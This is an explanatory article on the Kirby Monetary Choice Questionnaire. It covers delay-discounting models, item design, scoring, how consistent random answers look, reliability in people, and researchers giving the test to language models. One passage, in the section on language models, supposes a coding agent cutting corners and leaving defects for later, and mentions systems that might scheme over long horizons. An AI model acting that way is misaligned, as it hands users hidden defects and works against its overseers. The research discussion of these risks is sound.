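# The Kirby delay-discounting questionnaire as a measure of time preference in AI models

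## Delay discounting and why it is measured

The Kirby delay-discounting questionnaire, formally the Monetary Choice Questionnaire or MCQ-27, is a short test of how strongly a person prefers money now to more money later. Each of its 27 items offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger sum after a stated number of days. The psychologists Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published it in 1999 in a study of heroin users. Researchers have since begun to give it to AI language models.

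The first item in PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*, an entry in a catalogue of standard research measures, is "Would you prefer $54 today, or $55 in 117 days?" Waiting earns one dollar on 54, or about 5.8% a year at simple interest. The choice seems to reveal whether the respondent considers that return enough to justify the wait. A later item pairs $31 today with $85 in 7 days, and anyone who takes the money today gives up nearly three times as much to avoid waiting a week.

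Respondents may choose a smaller payment now over $55 later for several reasons, so we can't infer their motive from the choice alone. One may doubt that the $55 will ever arrive. Another may have rent due on Friday. A third may trust the payer, have money in the bank and simply like to have things sooner.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. *Delay Discounting* (Odum, 2011) gives nearly the same definition, and *Heroin and cocaine abusers have higher discount rates for delayed rewards* (Kirby and Petry, 2004) defines the discount rate as the speed of that fall. Researchers can't observe present value directly, so they infer it from choices. If a person is indifferent between $40 today and $100 in 30 days, the delayed $100 has a present value of $40 for her. Such a pair of amounts is called an indifference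 point.

Time preference is narrower and means caring more or less about an outcome because of when it happens, all else equal. The distinction comes from Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002). Their review of the economics of choices over time, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes. It reserves "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility (roughly, well-being). By these definitions, all three respondents above discount the $55, but only the third necessarily has a time preference. The questionnaire gives a rate of discounting, and its users often want to know about time preference, which they can't infer from that rate without further argument.

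Impulsivity is a broader trait than delay discounting, and psychologists also measure it with self-report questionnaires and games of risk. The PhenX Toolkit classes discounting as one "decision-making dimension of impulsivity". But a person can discount a delayed reward without acting impulsively. For example, a traveller who leaves the country next month may take the immediate $54 after careful thought.

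Present bias is extra weight on rewards available now, beyond what a constant rate of impatience would produce.

### The exponential and the hyperbola

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed, in a five-page article, that a person values future well-being by shrinking it in the same proportion for every period of waiting. For a single sum of money the model becomes

V = A × e^(−kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay in days, V the present value and k the discount rate per day. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's later dominance to its simplicity and its likeness to the formula for compound interest, and not to any research that had shown it to be true.

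The questionnaire rests on a different function, which the psychologist James Mazur put forward in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

This is a hyperbola, so value drops steeply over the first days of delay and more gently afterwards. A higher k again means steeper discounting. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, the documentation for a psychological testing program, points out that 1/k is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value. A person who is indifferent between the two options in the $54-or-$55 item has a k of about 0.00016, so money takes about 17 years to lose half its value for her. At a k of 0.25, the highest in the questionnaire, money loses half its value in four days.

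The two curves look similar, but their predictions differ when both rewards lie in the future. The person who values $100 in 30 days at exactly $40 today fits a hyperbola with k = 0.05, since 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = 40. She also fits an exponential with k of about 0.0305, which multiplies value by 0.4 every 30 days. The difference appears when she is offered either $50 on some date or $100 thirty days after it, and the first date approaches.

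| Days until the $50 | Days until the $100 | Hyperbola: value of $50 and of $100 | Exponential: value of $50 and of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | $12.50 and $18.18 | $8.00 and $6.40 |
| 10 | 40 | $33.33 and $33.33 | $36.84 and $29.47 |
| 0 | 30 | $50.00 and $40.00 | $50.00 and $40.00 |

Under the hyperbola, she plans two months ahead to wait for the $100. Ten days before the smaller payment she values the two options equally, and after that she prefers the $50. This switch is a preference reversal. Under the exponential, she prefers the $50 all along, because the shared part of the wait shrinks both values by the same factor, so the $100 is always worth 0.8 times as much as the $50. Under the hyperbola, that ratio is 0.8 when the $50 is available immediately and rises towards 2 as both payments move further into the future.

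Experimenters have reported reversals in people and in pigeons, and for a long time these reports were the main argument for the hyperbola. They are weaker evidence than they look because, as *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out, the exponential can also produce a reversal if the smaller reward has the higher k. In the example, raising the rate for the $50 to 0.04 cuts its value at 60 days to $4.54, below the $6.40 of the larger sum, but doesn't change the choice on the day the $50 is due. A higher rate for the smaller sum is plausible, since people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, a finding called the magnitude effect.

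Curve-fitting has not settled the matter either. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, compared smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked, and the hyperbola fitted better than the exponential in 74 of 89 comparisons. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* reports a preregistered attempt to predict reversals. The experimenters estimated each person's discount rates for £820 and for £1,000, then built questions around the delays at which each function implied that this person would switch. Among 107 participants, they found little evidence that either function could predict where a reversal would fall. The hyperbola had some advantage in prediction, while the exponential generally fitted the data better. The questionnaire's hyperbola is therefore best treated as a serviceable convention for turning choices into a number, which does not require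 that people discount in exactly that shape.

Present bias is another way to get a reversal. In the standard model, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set out, total utility is

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is the utility of the present period, u₁ that of the next, and so on. The factor δ is the ordinary, constant discount per period. The factor β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that is not now, once and by the same proportion. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. A pleasure worth 10 today then beats one worth 12 tomorrow, because the latter counts for only 8.4. Push both back a day and they count for 7 and 8.4, and the larger one wins. Ericson and Laibson's own illustration is a person who picks ice cream over kale for today and kale over ice cream for tomorrow.

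Every item of the MCQ-27 offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum later. No item offers a choice between two future sums, so the questionnaire cannot detect preference reversals, and a high k may reflect either present bias or steady impatience.

### Where the questionnaire came from

Kirby and Nino Maraković published a 21-item version in 1996 and reported that discount rates decrease as amounts increase, which is known as the magnitude effect. Kirby, Petry and Bickel published the 27-item version in 1999, in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. They offered 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls of similar age choices between $11 to $80 immediately and $25 to $85 after one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen on one randomly selected trial, so the choices were not wholly hypothetical.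 The addicts' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls, and participants with higher rates tended to report being more impulsive.

The questionnaire is still used mainly in addiction research, but it is also used in other fields. beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, a guide to scoring software, calls it the most widely used paper-and-pencil measure of delay discounting. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage*, which covers discounting among young people, seven of 20 samples had taken it or an adaptation of it. *The importance of time perspective in media multitasking behavior* used the 21-item form, and a study of patients recovering from anaesthesia used a nine-item form. In *Brief Assessments of Delay Discounting*, Wan, Green and Myerson (2025) tried leaving out the nine items with medium-sized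 rewards. Much of the questionnaire's appeal is practical, since it needs no equipment or trained staff and takes less than 15 minutes.

### What makes a test score trustworthy

Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when someone repeats the test or compares its parts. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos on Monday and 82 on Tuesday is unreliable. A scale can also be perfectly reliable but inaccurate, for example if it always shows five kilos too many.

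Construct validity is how far a score reflects the property it is named after. Evidence for it usually comes from agreement with other measures. PhenX Toolkit, for instance, gives a correlation of 0.82 between the questionnaire and computer-based discounting tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test measure the same thing, but much weaker evidence that they measure time preference, since a respondent who distrusts promises of later payment will distrust them in both.

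Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same property in the same way in two populations, and it matters whenever someone compares them. Suppose a teacher gives arithmetic word problems in English to native speakers and recent immigrants. The scores may be reliable in each group and may track arithmetic well among the native speakers, yet a gap between the groups could come entirely from differences in reading English. Anyone who says that a language model is more patient than a person because its k is lower assumes that measurement invariance holds between people and models.

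### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model produces an answer one token at a time, recomputing the probabilities after each one. The text it starts from is called the prompt. A prompt may include a persona, which is a description of the character the model should answer as, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children and no savings.

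The method a program uses to pick each token affects test results. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens appear. If a model gives a 60% probability to taking money today and 40% to taking money later, greedy decoding will choose "today" in all 100 runs, while sampling at those unaltered probabilities will choose it in about 60. The 100 identical answers aren't evidence of a firm preference, and an identical score on a second run isn't evidence of reliability, because greedy decoding guarantees identical results. The variation among sampled answers is also not equivalent to variation among 100 different people.

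Many models can also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and that the answer partly depends on. Experimenters can often switch it on or off. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, switched it off, used greedy decoding for their main results and repeated the work with sampling as a check. Their money prompts also differ from Kirby's in that a user describes an offer of one sum now or another later and asks for advice on which to choose. A model could sensibly advise patience whatever "preference" it may have.

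One reason to put such questions to models is that people ask them for financial advice. Around half of adults in the United States and Britain report doing so, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). For that paper, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 Americans write their own requests for help with spending and investing, then simulated lifetimes of following the replies. The replies implied unusually high patience. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) is a similar audit that starts from people's repeated answers about their risk tolerance. An auditor of advice cares whether it suits the person who receives it, not whether the model resembles a typical human.

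Researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments need them to reproduce human impatience, including preference reversals and the magnitude effect. A model that discounted at a constant rate, as textbook investors do, would be unsuitable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares reasoning models with human judgment and choice, includes a set of choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later amounts of money to test for this resemblance.

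The remaining motive concerns models that act as agents. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the MCQ-27 to language models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They start from the observation that developers increasingly deploy such systems to make decisions that trade near gains against distant consequences. A coding agent, for example, can cut a corner now and leave the defect for later. They also argue that a system that considers only the short term poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. This use of the questionnaire is the most demanding, because neither kind of agent is choosing between $54 and $55, and a k is informative about them only if it correlates with how they behave at work.

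## The 27 questions and how the answers become a number

Under Mazur's hyperbola, a respondent is indifferent between the two options of an item when

immediate = delayed / (1 + k × days)

Solving for k gives

k = (delayed / immediate − 1) / days

This k is the item's tie-point. Item 9, for example, offers $78 today or $80 in 162 days. Waiting adds 2.56%, and dividing that by 162 gives a tie-point of 0.000158. A respondent waits for the $80 if their k is lower than that and takes the $78 if it is higher. Each answer therefore sets an upper limit on k if the respondent waits and a lower limit if not. Enough answers at well-spaced tie-points narrow k to a small range.

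A tie-point converts easily to a yearly interest rate. Doyle, Chen and Savani (2011), in *New designs for research in delay discounting*, compare the hyperbola with the formula for simple interest. They are the same formula solved for different quantities, so the yearly rate is k × 365, or 5.8% for item 9. Compound interest gives nearly the same figure for that item (5.9%), but the two differ greatly at higher rates. For $55 today or $75 in 61 days, the simple rate is 218% a year and the compound rate is about 540%. The rates below are simple rates.

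### Nine tie-points, three times over

The 27 items fall into three bands of nine, based on the size of the delayed reward: $25 to $35, $50 to $60, and $75 to $85. These are the nine items in the large band, from the lowest tie-point to the highest. The amounts, delays and item numbers come from PhenX Toolkit's *Monetary-Choice Questionnaire*, a worksheet that lists all the questions.

| Item | Today | Later | Days | Later ÷ today | Tie-point k | Simple interest per year |
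|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $78 | $80 | 162 | 1.03 | 0.00016 | 5.8% |
| 17 | $80 | $85 | 157 | 1.06 | 0.00040 | 14.5% |
| 12 | $67 | $75 | 119 | 1.12 | 0.0010 | 37% |
| 15 | $69 | $85 | 91 | 1.23 | 0.0025 | 93% |
| 2 | $55 | $75 | 61 | 1.36 | 0.0060 | 218% |
| 25 | $54 | $80 | 30 | 1.48 | 0.016 | 586% |
| 23 | $41 | $75 | 20 | 1.83 | 0.041 | 1,513% |
| 19 | $33 | $80 | 14 | 2.42 | 0.10 | 3,713% |
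| 4 | $31 | $85 | 7 | 2.74 | 0.25 | 9,083% |

Each tie-point is roughly 2.5 times the one before, so the largest of the nine is nearly 1,600 times the smallest. The small and medium bands repeat these nine values almost exactly. At 0.041, for instance, the three choices are $14 today or $25 in 19 days, $27 or $50 in 21 days, and $41 or $75 in 20 days. Researchers can use this repetition to look for the magnitude effect, since a person with one fixed k would switch from "today" to "later" at the same place in all three bands.

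Respondents see the questions in a different order. The first four have tie-points of 0.00016, 0.006, 0.006 and 0.25 and mix the bands, so a person who wants to look consistent has to work out the pattern herself.

The formula uses only the delay and the ratio of the two sums, so changing the currency doesn't change the tie-points. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*, a brain-imaging study, used the same numbers in Chinese yuan, with ¥75 to ¥85 as the large band. But a yuan buys much less than a dollar, and people discount small sums more steeply. Doyle and colleagues expect that changing a set of questions from dollars to cents would move respondents towards the immediate reward. Two groups who answer the 27 items with the same numbers but in different currencies may therefore have different k values even if they are equally patient.

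### Scoring one respondent

Suppose a respondent takes the money today in items 9, 17, 12, 15 and 25 of the large band, and waits in items 2, 23, 19 and 4. In order of tie-point, her answers are today, today, today, today, later, today, later, later, later. She switches from today to later more than once, so no single k fits all her answers. Waiting for $75 rather than taking $55 in item 2 implies a k below 0.006, but refusing a better return for waiting in item 25 implies a k above 0.016.

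The scorer looks for the k whose predictions match the most answers. All values of k between two neighbouring tie-points predict the same nine answers, so the scorer has only ten sets of predictions to compare. In each set, the respondent takes the money today up to some point in the list and waits from there on.

| Prediction | k that goes with it | Her answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Later on all nine | 0.00016 | 4 |
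| Today on the lowest one | 0.00025 | 5 |
| Today on the lowest two | 0.00063 | 6 |
| Today on the lowest three | 0.0016 | 7 |
| Today on the lowest four | 0.0039 | 8 |
| Today on the lowest five | 0.0098 | 7 |
| Today on the lowest six | 0.026 | 8 |
| Today on the lowest seven | 0.065 | 7 |
| Today on the lowest eight | 0.16 | 6 |
| Today on all nine | 0.25 | 5 |

The k in the middle column is the geometric mean of the tie-points just before and after the switch, which is the square root of their product. For a switch after item 15, k is √(0.00255 × 0.00596) = 0.0039. At either end, only one side has a tie-point, so the scorer uses that tie-point as k.

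Two predictions tie for the best match, each agreeing with eight of her nine answers. CamCOPS resolves such ties by taking the geometric mean again, so her k in the large band is √(0.0039 × 0.0258) = 0.010. Her consistency score is 8/9, or 89%.

Suppose she also switches cleanly in the other two bands, after the sixth item in the small band (k = 0.0256) and after the fifth in the medium band (k = 0.0097). Her final score is the geometric mean of the three k values, the cube root of 0.0256 × 0.0097 × 0.0100, which is 0.0136. At that rate, money delayed by 74 days is worth half as much to her, and a bank would have to offer her about 495% a year to make her wait.

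The geometric mean suits a scale on which each step multiplies k. If a person scores 0.00025 in one band and 0.16 in another, the ordinary average is 0.08, which depends almost entirely on the larger number. The geometric mean is 0.0063, which is midway between the two scores when counted in steps. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of k for the same reason. The brain-imaging team took natural logs because the raw values were far from normally distributed.

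Some software also fits a single k to all 27 answers, which can give a noticeably different result. In the worked example in beezdiscounting, one respondent has band scores of 0.026, 0.064 and 0.065. Their geometric mean is 0.047, but the overall k for the same answers is 0.065, 38% higher. Published k values are hard to compare unless both papers state whether they used the geometric mean or the overall k.

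### Regression and the plain count

The lookup method treats every out-of-line answer as a mistake. A logistic regression, which Wileyto and others proposed in 2004, instead assumes that people waver when two options are close in value. In the form that CamCOPS documents, the probability of choosing the delayed reward is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)), with y = β₁(1 − delayed/immediate) + β₂ × days

Statistical software fits β₁ and β₂ to the respondent's answers. Both are normally negative. At a tie, p = 0.5 and therefore y = 0, which gives delayed/immediate = 1 + (β₂/β₁) × days. This is the same hyperbola as before, with k = β₂/β₁.

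For example, if β₁ = −3 and β₂ = −0.03, k is 0.01, and the formula gives a 1% chance of waiting for the larger reward ($80) in item 9, 32% in item 2, 63% in item 25 and 99% in item 4. An unexpected answer to item 2 or 25 therefore worsens the fit of these values only a little, while one to item 9 or 4 worsens it a lot. The lookup method gives every unexpected answer the same weight.

The regression works poorly when answers are very inconsistent or perfectly consistent. According to CamCOPS, inconsistent choices can produce a negative k, which would mean that rewards gain value with delay. If a respondent switches cleanly from one option to the other, every k between the two neighbouring tie-points fits the answers without error, and the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so no steepness gives the best fit. If someone chooses "later" 27 times, the answers set an upper limit on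 k but no lower limit.

The simplest alternative is to count the delayed choices. The respondent above chose the delayed reward in 3 small, 4 medium and 4 large items, or 11 of 27 (41%). This method doesn't assume that discounting is hyperbolic, and it still works when answers are inconsistent. *Discounting of delayed rewards* reports correlations above 0.97 between the count and the logarithm of k among 111 online participants.

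That agreement follows largely from the design. In a clean pattern, each additional "today" raises k by one step, and the steps are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. Across the ten possible clean patterns in the large band, the count and log k correlate at −0.998, whoever is answering. A high correlation between the two scores therefore isn't evidence that either measures patience. The count also doesn't distinguish a clean switch in the middle of each band from guesswork, since both can produce 13 delayed choices.

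### Floor, ceiling and the gaps between

Nine answers can be combined in 512 ways, but only ten of these are consistent. *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting*, a study of 310 university students, describes the scoring as ten choice patterns per band, with one k for each. Ties add a few in-between values, as in the example, but these come from inconsistent answers, not finer measurement.

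The gaps between the values are wide. If one person would wait only for a return of at least 100% a year and another only for at least 200%, they give the same nine answers in the large band, because none of its items has a tie-point between 93% and 218%. The other bands don't help much, since their tie-points are nearly the same.

The lower end of the scale is 5.8% a year. An agent that discounts at 5%, a common figure in finance, values the $80 in item 9 at $78.26, the $55 in item 1 at $54.13 and the $35 in item 13 at $34.13. The immediate alternatives are $78, $54 and $34, so it waits each time. These are the three least rewarding waits in the questionnaire, and the agent therefore chooses "later" on all 27 items. An agent that doesn't discount at all does the same, and so does one that would rather have money late than early. All three receive a k of 0.00016 and a consistency score of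 100%. Their answers show only that each agent's rate is below 5.8%, although the PhenX Toolkit worksheet describes small values of k as indicating "a lack of discounting".

A respondent who ticks the second box every time without reading also gets this score, because every item lists the immediate reward first. The questionnaire has no check question, such as a choice between $55 today and $50 next week, to catch someone who always picks the later reward.

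The questionnaire cannot distinguish between values of k above about 0.25. A respondent who takes $31 today over $85 in a week has a k of at least 0.249, but it could be 0.3 or 30. Researchers who study addiction and related problems have run into this limit. *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming* uses a 36-item version whose nine extra items, three per band, have tie-points up to 4.0, where $17 today would tie with $85 tomorrow. The extra items raise the number of assignable values from ten to 13, with all the new values at the impatient end. The lowest assignable value is unchanged, so the longer version is no better for very patient respondents.

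Present bias alone can also produce answers that look exactly like steady impatience. A respondent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 has only present bias, and she waits whenever 0.7 times the delayed reward exceeds the immediate one. In the large band, she chooses today on the five items with the lowest indifference k and later on the other four. These answers give her a k of 0.0098, and all nine are consistent with it. She values $80 at $56 whether it is 30 or 162 days away, but that k would put the value at about $62 for 30 days and $31 for 162 days.

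### Different rules, identical answers

Across the whole large band, as the tie-point rises, the delay gets shorter, from 162 days to 7, and the ratio of the two sums gets larger, from 1.03 to 2.74. This regularity is a bigger problem than the floor or the ceiling, because a respondent can ignore the money, or ignore the delay, and still switch exactly once.

The following six respondents decide in quite different ways. The two items shown are the ones on either side of the switch.

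| How the respondent decides | $55 today or $75 in 61 days | $54 today or $80 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 0.01 | $75 is worth $46.58: today | $80 is worth $61.54: later |
| Exponential, 0.01 per day | $75 is worth $40.75: today | $80 is worth $59.27: later |
| Present bias only, β = 0.7 | $75 is worth $52.50: today | $80 is worth $56.00: later |
| Waits if the delay is at most 45 days | 61 days: today | 30 days: later |
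| Waits if the later sum is at least 1.4 times as large | 1.36 times: today | 1.48 times: later |
| Waits if waiting earns at least 35 cents a day | 33 cents: today | 87 cents: later |

All six give the same 27 answers. Each therefore gets a k of 0.0097 and a consistency score of 100%, although the fourth does not use the sums and the fifth does not use the dates. A perfect consistency score is therefore not evidence that a respondent is discounting, which means weighing amount against delay.

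The delay rule is perfectly consistent in all three bands unless the respondent's limit is between 117 and 159 days. In the medium band, the question with the lowest tie-point has a wait of 117 days and the next has a wait of 160. Someone who is willing to wait up to 130 days will choose "later" for the first and "today" for the second, and will score 8 of 9 in that band. The ratio rises without exception in every band, so a respondent who considers only the ratio is always perfectly consistent.

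In a closely related analysis, Doyle and colleagues computed three values for each of Kirby's items: the discount rate at which an exponential discounter would be indifferent, the rate at which a hyperbolic discounter would be, and the dollars earned per day of waiting. Across the 27 items, the logarithms of the exponential and hyperbolic rates correlate at 0.9997, and dollars per day correlates with each at 0.98. A respondent who follows one of these models will therefore appear to follow the others too. Doyle and colleagues fairly note that Kirby's team did not intend to separate the models. The team needed a short test that would rank heroin users and controls, and which curve people follow matters little for ranking.

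It matters more when researchers break the score down by band. If the threshold in the dollars-per-day rule is raised to 60 cents, the respondent switches later in the small band than in the large one, because waiting for a small reward rarely earns 60 cents a day. Her k is 0.065 for small rewards, 0.025 for medium ones and 0.0098 for large ones. This looks like a strong magnitude effect, but she applies the same rule throughout. Doyle and colleagues note that the magnitude effect follows from this kind of discounting. A respondent who shows the effect may be more patient with large sums, or may just require a fixed amount of money per day of waiting.

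Better items can separate some of the rules. For example, two extra questions with a tie-point near 0.016 could offer $72 today or $80 in 7 days, and $22 today or $80 in 162 days. The hyperbolic respondent in the table waits in both cases. The respondent who accepts at most 45 days waits in the first question but takes the $22 in the second. The respondent who wants 1.4 times as much takes the $72 in the first and waits in the second. These two questions therefore distinguish three respondents who are indistinguishable on Kirby's original items.

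The exponential respondent gives the same two answers as the one with the 45-day limit, so pulling the two discounting curves apart takes more planning. Doyle and colleagues do it in reverse. They first write down the pair of rates that an item should have, and then solve for the delay at which both rates imply the same ratio of sums. One of their sets runs as follows:

- $217 now or $261 in 80 days
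- $727 now or $1,260 in 262 days
- $405 now or $1,000 in 483 days
- $252 now or $886 in 768 days

The hyperbolic tie-point rises from 0.0025 to 0.0033 per day down this list, while the exponential one falls from 0.0023 to 0.0016. A hyperbolic discounter with a rate of 0.0029 takes the money now in the top two questions and waits in the bottom two. An exponential discounter with a rate of 0.0020 does the opposite. The questions require a wait of over two years and cover a narrow range of rates, so many respondents would choose "now" all four times or "later" all four times, which would not show which kind of discounter they are. The delay and the ratio also rise together, so a person who looks only at the ratio would answer like a hyperbolic discounter, and one who looks only at the delay would answer like an exponential one.

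Doyle and colleagues examined an older procedure by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross that varies amounts and delays independently. It compares 30 immediate sums with $1,000 at each of seven delays, which can take up to 420 questions. This design identifies respondents who ignore the amounts or the delays, but the exponential and hyperbolic discount rates still correlate at 0.95.

### How consistent is a coin?

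Researchers use the consistency score to spot careless respondents, so they need to know what score random answers would get. A respondent who tossed a coin for every answer would score above 50%, because the scorer sees the answers first and then picks the k that agrees with the most of them.

The calculation goes band by band. Start from the prediction "later on all nine". A coin-tosser agrees with it 4.5 times on average. Now move through the ten predictions in order, changing one item at a time from "later" to "today". Each change raises the agreement by one if the respondent happened to answer "today" on that item, and lowers it by one if she answered "later". With a fair coin, the agreement therefore goes up or down at random nine times, and the scorer takes the highest point that it reaches. Counting through all 512 equally likely sets of answers gives this distribution:

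| Best agreement | Sets of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 8 of 9 | 64 | 12.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 162 | 31.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 192 | 37.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 84 | 16.4% |

Someone who answers by coin toss averages 6.46 consistent answers out of 9 in each band, or 72%. One coin-tosser in seven reaches 8 of 9 or better in a given band, and no set of answers can score below 5 of 9. Fitting a single k to all 27 answers leaves less room for luck, and the average falls to about 17.2 of 27, or 64%. The guide to beezdiscounting includes a simulated sample of 80 respondents whose consistency averages between 0.70 and 0.73 per band and 0.63 overall, very close to the coin-toss averages.

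Random answers give an average consistency score of 72%, so 85% is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect consistency. A group would average 85% if 47% of its members answered with perfect consistency and the rest answered at random. For a single respondent, 85% is somewhat better evidence of consistent answering, because averaging 85% over the three bands requires 23 agreements out of 27, and only 3.5% of random responders reach that. In a sample of a few hundred, some random responders will reach it, and a cut-off of 75% or 80% lets through many more.

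Random answers also produce a k that looks like a real preference. The ten predictions are symmetrical about the middle of the scale, so scores from random answers cluster there, at about 0.006. Read at face value, a k of 0.006 describes a moderately impatient person for whom money loses half its value when delayed by a little over five months.

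## Reliability and predictive value in people

A k value is useful only if the same person gets roughly the same value on retesting and the value correlates with something outside the questionnaire. In people, there is fairly strong evidence that k is stable and modest evidence that it correlates with anything else.

### Heroin users and controls

The earliest evidence comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, in which the discount rates of 56 heroin users were twice those of 60 controls. A gap this large would be rare if the two populations had the same discount rates (p = 0.004).

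A twofold difference in k means that the average heroin user would have taken the immediate money on only about two more of the 27 questions than the average control. Neighbouring tie-points in the questionnaire differ by a factor of about 2.5, so doubling k moves the switch from "today" to "later" by about three-quarters of an item in each band.

Psychologists usually express such a gap as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within the groups. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided comparison of averages, d was about 0.55. If the distributions are also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen heroin user would have a higher k than a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

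Kirby and Petry ran a similar comparison in 2004 with 27 heroin users, 41 cocaine users, 33 people who abused alcohol and 44 controls. They again gave participants a one-in-six chance of receiving one of their choices. The heroin and cocaine groups had higher discount rates than the controls (p < 0.001 for both), but the alcohol group's rates were not significantly higher (p = 0.44). The alcohol result is weak evidence of no difference, since a comparison of groups this size would fail to detect a true d of 0.45 about half the time.

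Abstinent heroin users had lower discount rates (k) than non-abstinent heroin users (p = 0.03), but the other two groups had no detectable difference by abstinence. Because the comparison was made at one time, it can't show whether giving up heroin lowers k or people with a low k find it easier to give up.

### Do people get the same score twice?

*Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (Strickland, Gelino and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of the MCQ-27's reliability. The researchers recruited 680 people through crowdsourcing and gave them the questionnaire about every three months for two years. Correlations between scores from any two sessions ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.83.

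Correlation alone doesn't show that scores stayed the same. If everyone's k doubled between sessions, the correlation would still be perfect, because the order of the respondents and the spacing of their logged scores would not change. Strickland and colleagues therefore also measured the average shift. They found that the ranking changed little and that the average shift was only 0.04 standard deviations of the individual changes.

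Other estimates are lower. Kirby's follow-up, *One-year temporal stability of delay-discount rates* (2009), found a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithms of people's discount rates measured a year apart. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 262 measures from 39 samples and found a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.72. They combined many different tests, including tests of probability discounting, the fall in a reward's value as it becomes less certain. Reliability was highest for adults, for money and for retests within a month.

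The last column of the following table converts each correlation into a probability. If two people's first scores are one standard deviation apart, this is the chance that the same person scores higher at the retest, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Source | Time between tests | Correlation | Same person higher again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strickland and colleagues | 3 months to 2 years | 0.83 | 85% |
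| Kirby (2009) | 1 year | 0.71 | 76% |
| Gelino and colleagues | various | 0.67 | 74% |

*Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a much lower correlation, 0.51, between the scores of 97 adults who took the questionnaire twice, about six months apart. At that level, whichever of two people scored higher the first time would score higher again just 66% of the time. Measurement noise is probably part of the reason the correlation is so low. The participants also completed a new seven-item scale, and their first scores on it correlated at 0.65 with their second scores on the questionnaire. The new scale thus predicted later questionnaire scores better than the earlier questionnaire scores did, which would be odd if the low retest correlation reflected only changes in the participants.

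A score can be stable without reflecting a stable time preference. A respondent who ignores the delays and chooses the later reward whenever it is at least 1.4 times the immediate one will get the same score two years later. So will a respondent whose answers depend on a low income, if the income stays low.

### Ranking people without a hyperbola

In *Discounting of delayed rewards*, Myerson, Baumann and Green (2014) found a correlation above 0.97 between the count of delayed choices and log k, whether they estimated k by Kirby's lookup procedure or by logistic regression. They favour the simple count.

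*Addictive use of digital devices in young children* used a German translation and found a correlation of −0.98 between the proportion of delayed choices and k (negative because more delayed choices mean a lower k). The researchers took this as a sign that the proportion measured discounting accurately, but the items' design would produce such agreement anyway.

Myerson's team also found that the proportions of delayed choices for small, medium and large rewards correlated above 0.80 with one another. This result is more informative because each proportion uses a different set of nine answers, so the scoring alone can't produce the agreement. Participants chose the delayed reward less often when the sums were small, which is the magnitude effect again. People who discounted more steeply than others at one reward size thus tended to do so at the other two, even though the overall level of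 discounting varied with reward size.

These correlations also explain why a shorter questionnaire might do. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, predicts the reliability of a test with n equivalent parts that correlate at r:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.80, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.92 for three bands and 0.89 for two, so dropping a band should lower reliability very little. Wan and colleagues dropped the nine medium-sized items and found about what the formula predicts. Internal consistency, or how well the items of one test agree with one another, stayed above 0.88, and scores for the two remaining amounts correlated above 0.69. The short form takes a third less time. It has the same lowest and highest tie-points and the same wide gaps between tie-points, so it is no better at the extremes.

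Wan and colleagues did the same with a questionnaire about delayed losses. The amount clearly affected choices about gains but had a far smaller effect on choices about losses. This counts somewhat against the idea that the magnitude effect arises only because people require a fixed sum of money for each day they wait. A person who applied that rule to losses as well should show the effect in both.

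Researchers can rank people without fitting a hyperbola, because counting each respondent's delayed choices gives nearly the same order as estimating k. They need the curve to say that money loses half its value for a respondent in 74 days, or to predict a choice at a delay that the questionnaire doesn't include, and the accuracy of such statements depends on the accuracy of the curve. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, note that researchers often interpret the parameters of these models as hidden components of the choice process, although few have examined how reliable the estimates are.

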